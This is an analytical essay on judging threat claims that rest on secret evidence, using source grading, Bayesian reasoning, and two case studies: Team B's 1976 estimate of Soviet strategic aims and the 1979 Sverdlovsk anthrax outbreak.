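# What distinguished vindicated from inflated threat claims based on secret evidence

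## Secret-evidence threat claims and how outsiders can weigh them

A secret-evidence threat claim is a public warning of a danger for which the claimant withholds some or all of the evidence. Governments make most of these claims, usually relying on an intelligence service to warn about another country's weapons or plans to attack. In 2003 the United States told the UN Security Council that Iraq had germ-weapons laboratories mounted on trucks, but Iraq had none. In the winter of 2021 to 2022 the United States warned that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine, and Russia invaded in February. When each warning was issued, the public had to rely heavily on the word of officials who would not fully explain how they knew. Since 2023 companies that build AI models have similarly warned that their models could help someone make a biological weapon, while withholding some of the evidence.

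Nearly everyone is an outsider to secret evidence, including voters, most legislators, journalists, and scientists without a security clearance. Outsiders cannot inspect the evidence, but they can often learn something about where it came from, whether anyone else has it, and how readily the claimant raises alarms. Intelligence analysts see more of the evidence, but they are in a similar position. Zlotnick observed in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, a paper for the CIA's in-house journal, that intelligence services usually work from incomplete evidence, which is why they qualify their conclusions with phrases like "very likely" and "better than even chance".

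### Why claimants withhold evidence

The oldest reason for keeping evidence secret is to protect sources. If six people attended a meeting and a minister reads out what one of them reported, the host country has a list of six suspects. Secrecy also protects methods, because people who learn that someone has intercepted their calls change their phones. With germ and chemical weapons, the evidence itself can be dangerous, because showing that a certain technique makes a pathogen deadlier partly reveals how to do it. An essay in War on the Rocks, a website on defence and foreign policy, defends official secrecy as a way to protect sources and methods, and adds that advisers speak more frankly in private. It also concedes that unscrupulous officials may abuse secrecy and that bad policy can follow.

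Each of these reasons for secrecy shields honest error as well as abuse. An agency that hides an informant's identity may also hide the fact that he left the factory two years before the events he describes. If it won't describe a laboratory test, outside chemists can't point out that the control sample was contaminated. When an agency withholds an experiment's details because the knowledge could be dangerous, the people shut out include the biologists best able to judge whether the experiment was sound.

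Audiences tend to take secrecy as a sign of quality, though it shows only that somebody thought the material worth protecting, not that it is true. Travers, Van Boven and Judd tested this tendency in three experiments in *The Secrecy Heuristic* (2014). In one, people gave secret information more weight than public information when they made recommendations about foreign political candidates. In another, they judged documents supposedly from the State Department and the National Security Council to be of higher quality when the documents were secret. The last experiment repeated that result with a National Security Council document, and participants also thought better of other people's decisions when those decisions rested on secret information. Partial disclosure may also be persuasive. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) used two survey experiments on nationally representative samples to argue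 that remarks from unnamed officials can raise support for using force, because people infer from them that the policy will succeed. Survey conditions are very different from a real war scare, but both papers suggest that the public is initially too willing to trust such claims.

### The parts of a claim and the three verdicts

Most threat claims combine several claims, and the evidence for each can differ a good deal. A claim about a weapons programme, for example, may cover whether it exists, how large it is, which agent, building and delivery system it involves, and how imminent the danger is. A satellite photograph may show that a building exists but not what it is for, while an informant may know the purpose but have no idea of the timetable.

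Scoring each part of a claim separately helps outsiders avoid the common mistake of treating good evidence that a programme exists as evidence that it is large or that an attack is near. In an invented example, an outsider thinks it 70% likely that a programme exists, 50% likely that it is large if it exists, and 40% likely that an attack is near if it is large. The probability that the full claim is true is then 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 14%. Each detail a single source adds makes the story more vivid but less likely to be true as a whole, because that detail must also be right.

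A claim is vindicated if later evidence confirmed its core, inflated if that evidence showed it to be false or much exaggerated, and unresolved if the evidence never settled the matter. An unresolved claim should not be read as half true, because its truth is still unknown. The core is what the claimant wanted people to believe and act on, so a warning can be vindicated even if several of its details were wrong. These verdicts don't depend on the claimant's honesty, since sincere people have inflated threats and a liar can turn out to be right by luck.

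### Four kinds of source

The strongest human source is someone who saw, did or handled the thing reported. A scientist who ran a production line can give details that nobody could make up from newspaper reports. But such a source may know their own workshop well and the rest of the programme only by rumour, and a defector who wants asylum or money has reason to sound important.

A single unverified source may tell exactly the same story as a validated one. Source validation means checking that a source is who they say they are, had the access they claim, and has no hidden motive or controller. Outsiders can easily confuse the two kinds of source because officials will describe both as "an eyewitness". The agency usually withholds whether it had met the source or spoken to their former colleagues.

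Technical samples are physical evidence, such as soil, blood, a leaf, or a fragment of a shell. A second laboratory can test them, which is their great advantage. But a sample can become contaminated on its way to the laboratory, and even a sound result often proves less than the claim requires, since finding a poison in a field does not show who put it there. Inference, finally, is a conclusion drawn from indirect signs such as budgets, purchases, photographs of roofs, or what an enemy would sensibly want. Nobody has seen the thing itself, so the conclusion depends heavily on the analyst's assumptions, which may be good ones.

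*From Unreliable Sources*, a philosophical essay on intelligence from human informants, distinguishes transmitting information from generating knowledge. A lone uncorroborated source can only transmit, so what the listener receives is no more reliable than the source, and every extra link loses some information. The essay measures reliability as the share of information that survives transmission. If a source passes on with reliability 0.9 something that reached them with reliability 0.5, the result is 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45. Direct access matters so much because hearsay compounds these losses.

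Several weak sources can together provide knowledge that none of them had. In the essay's example, an analyst wants a seven-digit code and asks an informant who cannot remember it to blurt out any number. That answer is worthless alone, but if a second, unconnected informant blurts out the same seven digits, the chance of coincidence is one in ten million, and the analyst has very probably learned the code. The analyst first has to rule out a common origin, such as both informants thinking of a local taxi firm's number.

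The example also shows that agreement between informants should count for more when they agree on a detail that is hard to guess. Two informants who separately describe the same unusual valve in the same building are stronger evidence than two who both say that a country "has a secret plant", which many people might guess.

Corroboration must be independent, meaning that it comes from evidence that does not depend on the original source or on the same laboratory. In circular reporting, one source's story reaches analysts through several channels, and they mistake it for several sources. An adversary can also deliberately create false agreement by planting many false sources that back one another up, as described in the essay.

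### Five questions for every case

The same five questions apply to a germ-weapons accusation from 1981 and to a company's safety report from last month.

1. What was the source, and did it have direct access?
2. What corroborated it, and was that corroboration independent?
3. What did the institution making the claim stand to gain from it?
4. What political pressure bore on the people who judged the evidence or presented it?
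5. How good was the chance that someone could later check the truth?

Institutional incentives and political pressure overlap but can conflict. Institutional incentives persist whoever is in office. An air force defending its budget, for example, gains from a formidable enemy under any government. Political pressure comes from particular leaders who want a particular answer at a particular time. When it works, it leads to politicisation, which means bending intelligence judgments, or the way officials present them, towards what policymakers want. This can happen even after analysts write a careful report, if a speechwriter deletes the caveats.

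Some threat claims are much easier to verify later than others. A predicted invasion either happens or doesn't, while a hidden laboratory may stay hidden for decades, which skews the record of settled cases. Claims about biological weapons are among the harder ones to check. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological and toxin weapons and requires their destruction, but it has no inspection system. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up*, from the security non-profit NTI, still listed compliance and verification among the subjects under negotiation in 2026.

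### How intelligence services grade their sources

Intelligence services have long used a formal system to grade how far to believe a report. The British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division devised it in the Second World War, and NATO and many armies still use versions of it. Under this system, called the Admiralty code or the NATO system, an officer gives the source a letter for reliability, based mainly on its past record, and gives the information a number for credibility, based on how well it fits with everything else known. A report from a usually reliable source that is possibly true is graded B3. The officer is supposed to make the two judgments independently, which is reasonable because good sources sometimes pass on false information and known liars sometimes tell the truth.

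In *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, Samet (1975) asked 37 US Army captains near the end of an intelligence course what the grades meant to them. One task was to state the probability that a report was true when it carried only a reliability grade or only an accuracy grade, and the average answers look orderly.

| Source reliability | Average probability (Samet) | Information credibility | Average probability (Samet) |
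|---|---|---|---|
| A, completely reliable | 86% | 1, confirmed by other sources | 93% |
| B, usually reliable | 73% | 2, probably true | 79% |
| C, fairly reliable | 57% | 3, possibly true | 61% |
| D, not usually reliable | 36% | 4, doubtful | 38% |
| E, unreliable | 18% | 5, improbable | 21% |
| F, no basis for judging | none | 6, no basis for judging | none |

The averages don't show how widely the officers disagreed. Their figures for a "fairly reliable" source ran from 40% to 80%, so one officer could write C to mean slightly worse than even odds and another could read it as a strong endorsement. Each officer gave fairly consistent figures in two sessions a fortnight apart.

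Only ten of the 37 officers treated the letter and the number as independent. The rest assumed that a report from a B source would probably be graded 2, one from a C source 3, and so on. Samet also cites an earlier Army field exercise in which such matched pairs made up 87% of all the grades given, and B2 alone made up 74%, even though the system has 36 possible grades. When the letter and number conflicted, Samet's officers gave more weight to the number. They gave an average probability of 75% to a report from an unreliable source that other sources had confirmed (E1), and 38% to an improbable report from a completely reliable source (A5). Samet suggested replacing both scales with a single figure for the likelihood that the report is true.

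Fifty years later the code is still in use and the doubts remain. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) tested 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts and 175 members of the public, and the two groups judged in much the same way. The analysts rated E1 reports as more likely to be accurate than A5 reports, as Samet's officers had, but they rated A5 information as more trustworthy. The public also found A5 more trustworthy but showed no clear preference on accuracy. The word "trust" seems to draw attention to the speaker and away from what the speaker said, which matters when a government asks for trust. An earlier study had found that people judge less consistently when the two grades clash. Kelly and colleagues traced most of that effect to the way the study scored its answers, but they leave the question open.

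Irwin and Mandel (2019), in *Improving information evaluation for intelligence production*, argue that methods for grading sources mask subjectivity in intelligence assessment when they should guide it. A letter grade looks like a measurement, even though it rests on an analyst's judgment. An adversary can also exploit a grade based on past accuracy by feeding a service accurate trivia through one informant until he earns an A, then using him to pass on the one lie that matters.

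*From Unreliable Sources* raises the most fundamental objection, that the code never combines reliability and credibility. The essay argues that reliability corresponds to how probable the report would be if the claim were true, and credibility to how probable the claim was beforehand. Those are two of the quantities needed to calculate how probable the claim is now. People then tend to use one and forget the other. Some believe a trusted source about something highly implausible. Others keep their prior view whatever the sources report, as Israeli intelligence did in 1973 when informants warned of Egypt's coming attack.

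### A worked example

Combining the two takes simple arithmetic. The numbers below are illustrative. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a country has a secret germ-weapons plant, and a foreign agency then announces that the plant exists. Suppose also that the agency would issue this warning 90% of the time if the plant were real. If there were no plant, it would still do so 30% of the time, because of a bad informant, a misread photograph or pressure from a minister.

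Imagine 100 such situations. In 20 of them the plant is real, and the agency warns in 18. In the other 80 there is no plant, and the agency warns in 24. That makes 42 warnings, of which 18 are right, or about 43%. The shorter route uses the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a report is if the claim is true than if it is false. Here it is 90% divided by 30%, or 3, and the rule is:

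odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

A chance of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying by 3 gives 3 to 4, which is three chances in seven, or 43% again. Arbital's *High-speed intro to Bayes's rule* uses the same figures for a medical test, with one sick patient for every four healthy ones.

Suppose instead that the agency would warn 80% of the time even if there were no plant. The likelihood ratio falls to 90 divided by 80, or 1.125, and the warning raises belief from 20% to only about 22%. The informant and the press conference may be the same, but the warning is weaker evidence because the agency would probably have issued it anyway. Incentives and political pressure matter because they can raise this false-alarm rate. An agency that sincerely sees danger everywhere tells its audience as little as one that raises false alarms on purpose.

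The prior also matters. If it is 2% instead of 20%, the more selective agency's warning raises belief to just 6%. Silence is also evidence, since belief would drop from 20% to about 3% if that agency looked and said nothing.

Nobody knows these percentages in a real case, as the method's own users have acknowledged. *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, which describes CIA analysts' trials of the method, records many limitations and reservations, and calls their Middle East study the least satisfying of three. An outsider does better to try a range of values. If the false-alarm rate might be anything from 30% to 80%, belief after the warning should be between 43% and 22%, and anyone who claims to be nearly certain must have other evidence or a much higher prior.

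A second report can shift belief more than any refinement of the first. If another agency with its own informant announces the same plant, and its warning also has a likelihood ratio of 3, the odds rise from 3:4 to 9:4 and belief rises from 43% to about 69%. If the second agency merely repeated what the first one told it, it was equally likely to announce the plant whether or not the plant exists, so the ratio is 1 and belief stays at 43%. Real cases often fall in between, with two agencies that hold some separate evidence but also read each other's reports. If hearing the first warning makes the second agency 90% likely to join in when there is a plant and 60% likely when there isn't, the ratio is 1.5 and belief rises to about 53%.

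## Team B's estimate of Soviet power, 1976

In 1976 the CIA gave Team B, a panel of outside experts, access to its secret files on Soviet nuclear forces. The panel concluded that the Soviet Union wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war, that its leaders might expect to achieve military superiority within ten years, and that American intelligence had played down the danger. Satellites had photographed Soviet missile silos and bombers, but very few people with direct access could say what Soviet leaders meant to do with them. The panel's case was therefore largely inference from military writings, Russian history and the scale of the arms programmes.

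### How the critics got in

Every year the US intelligence agencies wrote a National Intelligence Estimate, their formal joint judgment, on Soviet forces for intercontinental war. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of prominent outsiders who advised the White House, thought these estimates were too low. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence described what followed in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978). In August 1975 the board's chairman asked President Ford to authorise a "competitive analysis". William Colby, then director of the CIA, suggested with the support of all the agency heads that the board first examine an estimate already in preparation. The board found that estimate weak and repeated its request in April 1976. George Bush, who had by then replaced Colby, agreed. A second refusal would have been awkward, since the estimates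 of the 1960s had badly underrated the Soviet missile build-up.

Team B consisted of three panels, though the name usually refers to the third. The first two dealt with missile accuracy and air defences, and the committee thought their exchanges with the agencies the most rewarding. The third, on Soviet objectives, was led by Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia. Its other members were the academic William Van Cleave, Thomas Wolfe of the RAND Corporation, and two retired generals, Daniel Graham and John Vogt. Five advisers joined them, including Paul Nitze, a veteran of Cold War defence policy, and Paul Wolfowitz, then at the government's arms-control agency. *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), the panel's report, which the CIA has since released, states in its introduction that the organisers chose people known for "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat. The panel had at most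 twelve weeks and admitted that the haste had left flaws.

### Reading intentions

The agencies relied mainly on what they could photograph or intercept. Team B accepted most of that data but objected to how the agencies interpreted it. Pictures of missiles don't show what the missiles are for, so analysts had to make assumptions about their purpose. The panel thought the agencies had assumed, without noticing, that Soviet leaders thought like American ones, an error it called mirror-imaging. Because Americans regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide, the agencies took for granted that Moscow wanted missiles only to deter an attack.

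Team B started with what Soviet leaders told their own officials. It took these statements as a literal guide to policy, reasoning that rulers who say one thing and mean another confuse their subordinates. It dismissed the same leaders' milder statements to Westerners as propaganda. It then looked for a single purpose behind programmes that the agencies had assessed separately, such as civil defence, hardened command posts, bombers and missile-defence research, and concluded that they were all part of a drive for world dominance.

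This was reasonable to attempt, and explicit assumptions are better than hidden ones. But once the panel had decided what Moscow's purpose was, it could reinterpret almost any contrary evidence. For example, it accepted that Moscow had usually avoided rash adventures and had backed down in confrontations with the United States, but it attributed this caution to military weakness and expected it to fade as Soviet strength grew.

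### The Backfire bomber

The Backfire was a new Soviet bomber, and everyone agreed that it could strike western Europe and China. They disagreed about whether Moscow also meant it for the United States. Recent CIA analysis put its radius, the distance it could fly out and still return without refuelling, at about 1,850 to 2,100 nautical miles. Most of the intelligence community put it at about 2,800. Team B thought this disagreement mattered little because the aircraft could refuel in the air.

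Team B's report fairly listed the evidence against its own view: the Soviets had no large tanker fleet, their crews had practised refuelling very little, and they had flown only short missions so far. Its counterargument relied on a forecast that Backfire production would probably reach "perhaps 500 aircraft" by early 1984. Together with the Fencer, a smaller strike aircraft already in production, that was more than the Soviets seemed to need for targets around their border, so the report concluded that some Backfires were probably meant for other missions.

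The Soviets actually had 235 Backfires, according to *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a retrospective that Garthoff, a former analyst and arms negotiator, wrote for the CIA. Team B's forecast was more than twice that number, so its argument about a surplus also failed. The Soviet air force trained and deployed the Backfire for war in Europe and Asia, as the CIA had expected. Team B had also pointed out that the Americans counted the FB-111, a bomber with an even shorter range, as a strategic weapon because they planned to refuel it. This argument assumed that the Soviets would think as the Americans did, an error known as mirror-imaging, which Team B's report treated as the agencies' worst fault. American analysts had made the same error in 1954, when they forecast 850 Soviet tanker aircraft by 1959 because they assumed that Soviet planners shared their interest in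 intercontinental bombing. The Soviets never acquired more than about 70.

### The detector nobody could find

American missile submarines were the hardest part of the US deterrent to destroy in a surprise attack, because an enemy first had to find them in the open ocean. The 1975 estimate gave the Soviet navy little chance of doing so within ten years. Team B disagreed, arguing that finding the submarines must be among Moscow's highest priorities and that Soviet scientists had worked on the problem since the late 1950s. From the mid-1960s they had invested heavily in methods that do not depend on sound, such as detecting a submarine's magnetism or its wake, which American experts understood poorly. Team B wrote that after all this effort, "the absence of a deployed system by this time is difficult to understand". It added that the Soviets had perhaps already deployed such systems and would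 deploy more.

No such threat ever appeared, as Garthoff notes. But the reasoning was faulty even before anyone knew the outcome, because it left nothing that American intelligence could have observed that would count against the detector:

1. If analysts find a working detector on a Soviet ship, the claim is true.
2. If they find heavy research but no detector, the Soviets may have hidden the detector. This was the position in 1976.
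3. If they find neither, a navy that can hide a detector can presumably hide the research as well.
4. If they search harder and still find nothing, the Soviets must be even better at hiding things than anyone thought.

If a claim would survive every possible result, no result can support it. An analyst who would become more confident that the detector exists after seeing a sign of it must become less confident after seeing none. Suppose, for illustration, that the analyst starts with a 20% belief in the detector. If it exists, there is a 60% chance that some sign of it would have turned up by now. If it does not, there is a 5% chance of a false sign. A sign would then have a likelihood ratio of 60 divided by 5, or 12, and would raise belief from 20% to 75%. Finding no sign would have a ratio of 40 divided by 95, or about 0.42, and would lower belief to just under 10%.

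The analyst can avoid lowering the 20% estimate only by supposing that Soviet concealment was perfect. Silence would then be equally likely with or without a detector, so the estimate would stay at 20%. Silence would raise it only if silence were more likely with a detector than without one, as it might be if Soviet scientists had published freely on the subject and then abruptly stopped. Team B argued instead from the size of the effort, but one would also expect a decade of heavy spending with no visible result if the problem were very hard.

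The panel's formal conclusion was milder. It held that the chance of Soviet success was not zero and that scientists with no stake in the answer should review the evidence. That advice was sensible, and it did not depend on the suggestion that a detector might already be at sea.

### Money and shelters

Team B's claims about Soviet military spending were better supported, at least at first. A source who had examined the 1970 Soviet defence budget in detail reported a figure twice the American estimate, and the agencies had since accepted that they had underestimated spending by about that much for a decade or more. This direct evidence supported a claim about how much Moscow spent. The panel went further and declared that defence had "an almost absolute first call on available resources" and that the civilian economy was unlikely to restrain strategic forces in the foreseeable future.

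Growth in Soviet defence spending was already slowing. US estimates put it at 4 to 5% a year after 1976, but in 1982 CIA analysts worked out that it had averaged about 2%, with almost no growth in weapons purchases. Garthoff reports that the new figures reached Congress in 1983 with little publicity. The lower figures do not prove that civilian needs caused the slowdown, but they are hard to reconcile with a military that could have whatever it asked for.

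Team B also cited civil defence as evidence that Moscow meant to survive a nuclear war. The Soviet goal was to keep casualties under 10 million, and Team B saw no reason why current efforts would not achieve this. A later CIA study put immediate casualties at about 100 million, including 60 million dead, even if everyone reached the urban shelters. If the authorities also evacuated the cities in time, the figure was still 40 million. These estimates concern a war that never happened, so they are weaker evidence than a count of bombers, but they are far above the Soviet goal.

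### What the panel got right

The official estimates had indeed run low, and for years. In the early 1960s the agencies had just discovered that the "missile gap" in Moscow's favour did not exist, and they then made the opposite mistake. Garthoff, who is otherwise scathing about Team B, gives the forecasts for Soviet intercontinental missile launchers:

| Year of estimate | Forecast | Actual number |
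|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 400 to 700 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| 1965 | 500 to 1,000 by mid-1975 | 1,601 |
| 1966 | 800 to 1,200 by mid-1976 | 1,601 |

The cause was much as Team B described it. The estimators assumed that Moscow wanted only enough missiles to deter an attack. Garthoff himself finds it hard to understand why they did not expect the Soviets to want at least as many as the Americans had. The Senate committee agreed that outside review was legitimate and that some of the panel's criticisms were valid. The CIA had also begun to review its own forecasts in a February 1976 paper, *The Track Record in Strategic Estimating*.

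Defenders make the larger claim that Team B understood Soviet doctrine. Malcolm Wallop, a Republican on the Senate committee, argued that Soviet military literature consistently treated nuclear war as winnable, and that the estimators had refused to take this seriously. In *From the Archives* (2025), the National Institute for Public Policy still credits the panel with changing how the CIA judged the Soviet threat, and holds that mirror-imaging persists in American assessments. Garthoff thinks Team B's direct effect on the estimates was small.

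The core of Team B's claim was inflated. Soviet officers did write about fighting and winning a nuclear war, but armies plan to win wars that their governments hope to avoid, so such writings are weak evidence that the government wants the war or expects to come out of it well. Team B had warned of a threat that might peak between 1980 and 1983, and the invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 must have looked like the start of it. Yet in 1981 Soviet intelligence began an exceptional alert against a surprise nuclear attack by the West, and its alarm was greatest in late 1983. By 1986, the end of the ten-year period the panel had considered, Mikhail Gorbachev was pressing for disarmament. Garthoff concedes that nobody can fully settle what Soviet leaders believed, but he finds no evidence that they ever thought decisive superiority was within reach.

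### The official scorecards

The Senate committee declined to judge which side was right about the Soviet Union and examined only procedure. Wallop objected that nobody can judge the quality of an estimate without asking whether it was accurate. His objection was fair, although in 1978 it was still too early to know much of the answer.

An internal CIA review of April 1989, reported by Garthoff, found that every annual estimate from 1974 to 1986 had overstated how fast the Soviets would modernise their strategic forces. The intelligence agencies had overestimated the initial deployment of 10 of 17 new or improved weapons and underestimated only one. From 1978 to 1985, even the lowest figure in their range for Soviet warheads was above the true number. They had expected a new heavy bomber in 1978, but it arrived in 1988.

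Team B urged the agencies to raise their estimates at about the time those estimates became too high. It had good evidence that earlier estimates had been too low, and it treated this as evidence that the current ones were too low as well. The panel bears little of the blame for the later overestimates. Garthoff traces those of missile accuracy, for instance, to Soviet tests in 1977 and 1978 that went better than expected.

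### Who wanted the answer

Members of the advisory board, which already believed the estimates were too low, helped choose the panel. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded that the panel's composition had "predetermined" the outcome. Gary Hart, a Democrat on the committee, called the exercise little more than camouflage for a political effort to make the estimates bleaker. Another Democrat, Daniel Patrick Moynihan, saw nothing wrong with picking critics to find out why earlier estimates had misled, and critics can indeed be useful without being neutral. But a panel chosen for its pessimism would probably have reported a grave threat whether or not there was one, so readers had to judge its report by its arguments, most of which were secret.

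The politics of 1976 also encouraged a more alarming estimate. Ronald Reagan was challenging Ford for the Republican nomination and attacking détente, the policy of easing tension with Moscow. Negotiators were working on a second treaty to limit strategic weapons and disagreed over whether to count the Backfire. Meanwhile, some of the advisory board's members were helping to set up the Committee on the Present Danger, which wanted to abandon both détente and the treaty talks.

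Team B made the reverse accusation, that the agencies had softened their judgments to suit arms control. It noticed that the agencies' view of what Moscow could afford to spend on missile defence had shifted in step with American policy between 1967 and 1972, and it called this circumstantial evidence. Garthoff describes a more direct case from 1969, in which the pressure was toward a more alarming estimate. An aide to Defense Secretary Melvin Laird objected to a passage saying that the Soviets could not expect to attack the United States without suffering unacceptable retaliation, and the CIA's director removed it. The State Department put it back as a dissent.

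Details of the exercise leaked to the press several times while it was under way, against the orders of both Bush and the board's chairman, and the Senate committee could not establish who was responsible. Ford had lost the election to Jimmy Carter by the time the panel's report appeared in December. On 26 December the New York Times carried the view that Team B had turned the official estimate "around 180 degrees". The committee, which had seen the classified record, found this was wrong, but newspaper readers could not check it.

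## The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak, 1979

Team B argued mostly from what Soviet leaders probably intended, whereas the next major American accusation against Moscow began with a physical event. In April 1979 people in the south of Sverdlovsk, an industrial city of 1.2 million just east of the Ural mountains, fell ill with fever, coughs and breathlessness, and many died within days. On 11 April doctors confirmed anthrax, a bacterial disease that mainly kills sheep and cattle. Hospital staff placed the dead in coffins with chlorinated lime. Fire crews washed down buildings and trees, police shot stray dogs, and clinics vaccinated about 80% of the 59,000 adults they considered eligible. The worst-hit district lay just south of Compound 19, a military microbiology laboratory.

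The US government concluded that anthrax had escaped from illegal weapons work at the laboratory, while the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The core of the American account was right, though outsiders could not test either account on site until thirteen years later.

### What Washington had

The first rumours reached US intelligence in October 1979. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001), a collection of declassified papers, summarises a CIA report from that month in which a Soviet émigré described an accident at a germ-warfare institute in Sverdlovsk, with 40 to 60 deaths. The CIA thought this was too little evidence to blame a weapons store. Early in 1980 an émigré publication in Frankfurt added claims of an explosion, a cloud of anthrax and about a thousand deaths. Analysts went back to satellite images and intercepts from spring 1979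 and found possible signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and of a visit to the city by the Soviet defence minister.

None of the human sources seems to have had direct access, since most were repeating what Soviet doctors had told them. The images were independent of the émigrés' accounts and showed an emergency, but not its cause.

By March 1980 the agencies were much more confident. The Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* blamed an accident at the military facility and found a "high probability" that an active germ-warfare programme continued there. The State Department agreed that the accident was evidence of weapons stocks but did not agree that it proved current production.

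The US embassy asked Moscow for an explanation on 17 March 1980, while the members of the Biological Weapons Convention were in Geneva reviewing the treaty. The Soviet army had invaded Afghanistan three months earlier, and leaks from the White House made the charge public before Moscow replied. The U.S. Embassy in Moscow's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union to the Department* (1980) gives the text of the Soviet reply, which came on 20 March. Moscow described an ordinary outbreak among animals, and intestinal anthrax in people who had eaten uninspected meat. It called the American question a pretext for undermining the treaty. Any government that wanted to show the Soviets cheating had a motive to blame a laboratory, but Moscow's motive to blame contaminated meat was at least as strong.

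### The tainted-meat explanation

Soviet officials offered little more until 1986, when Mikhail Gorbachev's government began to relax its secrecy. That August, four physicians who had dealt with the outbreak briefed Matthew Meselson, a Harvard molecular biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons. In April 1988 a Soviet delegation lectured to more than 200 scientists and officials in the United States.

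In *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson (1988) set out the Soviet account, in which a plant near the city made 29 tons of bone meal for animal feed without sterilising it properly. The feed went on sale on 25 March, and livestock began to sicken four days later. Owners slaughtered sick animals and sold the meat privately, without the required inspection. Ninety-six people caught anthrax, 79 in the intestines and 17 through the skin, and 64 died. Almost a third of the people with intestinal anthrax worked at one ceramics factory, where infected meat had been on sale.

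The Soviet account of tainted meat was plausible. The region had recorded 35 anthrax outbreaks between 1956 and 1968. In 1927 an outbreak in Yaroslavl, probably from sausage, had killed 27 people, and in 1952 a single lot of imported bone meal had infected hundreds of pigs in and around Ohio. A leaflet printed in Sverdlovsk on 18 April 1979 warned residents not to buy meat from private sellers. Moscow therefore did not invent the meat explanation in 1980 to answer Washington, though it could still have been a cover story from the start.

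Meselson also had a scientific reason to doubt the American version. He had worked on the evidence at the CIA in 1980, and he explained the problem in the Future of Life Institute podcast *Anthrax, Agent Orange, and Yellow Rain* (2019). Textbooks gave inhaled anthrax an incubation period of about a week at most. A cloud of spores passes in minutes or hours, so people should have stopped falling ill by the middle of April, yet classified sources reported deaths over six weeks. American analysts explained this by supposing that the cloud killed the first victims and contaminated meat killed the later ones. Meselson thought the six weeks of deaths made an airborne release harder to accept.

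In 1988 he called the Soviet account "plausible and consistent" with what scientists knew of earlier outbreaks, and the next year he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it. *Anthrax Epidemic in Sverdlovsk 1979 and Soviet Compliance* (1986), a memo by a member of the US National Academy of Sciences' arms-control committee, had also judged the Soviet account "very likely to be true" and most émigré testimony hearsay. Its author sensibly added that even if the epidemic was natural, the Soviets might still be doing secret weapons work, and Washington should keep pressing them about it.

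### Evidence that fitted both stories

Most of the evidence the two sides cited in the 1980s fit both explanations about equally well. Police would have set up roadblocks either to stop infected meat or to seal off a contaminated district. The Soviets blamed feed for livestock deaths south of the city, but a cloud of anthrax could also have killed the animals. Doctors could not tell inhaled from swallowed anthrax by symptoms alone, because in both cases the bacteria release the same toxin into the blood.

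The Soviet physicians had shown colour autopsy photographs of bleeding sores along the intestines. These impressed their audience, but late in the disease the blood carries bacteria to most organs, so sores in the gut do not prove that the infection began there. Official silence was also weak evidence, since the Soviet government then withheld even routine health statistics.

Three kinds of evidence could show whether bad meat or a cloud of spores had caused the outbreak: the lymph nodes in the victims' chests, where the victims had been during the day, and the weather. Inhaled spores do their earliest serious damage in the nodes between the lungs. Bad meat sold by many private traders should make people ill all over a city, while a cloud should make them ill along a line downwind. But the Soviet state controlled the bodies, the victims' names and the city, and it gave no outside investigator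 access to them.

### How it was settled

The first break came from Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region in 1979. In February 1992, as president of Russia, he told President George Bush that an accident at a weapons installation had caused the outbreak, and in May he told a newspaper that "the KGB admitted that our military developments were the cause". This was weaker evidence than a confession that hurts the person making it, because Yeltsin was confessing for a regime he had helped to bring down. He also gave no details, and the head of his own disarmament committee soon expressed doubt. The law he signed in April, promising pensions to the victims' families, was perhaps better evidence, since it committed his government to pay.

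The physical evidence came from Russian pathologists who had performed autopsies in 1979 and still had notes and preserved tissue. *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* (Meselson, 1993) reported their finding that the victims had inhaled the spores. The damage was concentrated in the chest. A later medical review, *Does Bacillus anthracis Lethal Toxin Directly Depress Myocardial Function*, describes extensive infection, bleeding and swelling in and around the chest lymph nodes of 41 victims.

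That established how people caught the disease, but not where the spores came from. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994), a study in the journal Science, used a map to find the source. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team worked from a government list of 68 dead, compiled for pensions, and checked the names against gravestones, autopsy notes and hospital lists. Jeanne Guillemin, a sociologist, led interviews with the families and friends of 43 of the dead, and with nine survivors or their relatives, about where each patient had been in early April.

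The team gathered data on 77 patients and knew where 66 of them lived and worked. It mapped these 66 by their probable daytime locations, and 57 fell in a narrow strip about 4 km long, running from the laboratory to the southern edge of the city. Three of the other nine lived in the strip, so the team mapped them at home instead, bringing the total to 60. This adjustment makes the result look slightly stronger, but 57 would have been convincing enough.

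The cases of five reservists fixed the date of exposure. The men lived and worked elsewhere but had attended army classes at Compound 32, the base next to the laboratory. According to relatives and one diary, the classes began on Monday 2 April, and the men went home each evening. The first recorded patient fell ill on 4 April. Between those dates, the wind blew along the strip only on 2 April, when the city's airport reported a north-north-west wind from four in the morning until seven in the evening.

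The same line, extended into the countryside, passed through six villages where livestock had died. In Abramovo, 50 km from the laboratory, seven sheep and a cow died or had to be slaughtered between 5 and 10 April. These were the earliest animal losses for which the team could find a confirmed diagnosis. The Soviets had dated the first animal case to March, before any person fell ill, which had been one of the better arguments that contaminated meat caused the outbreak.

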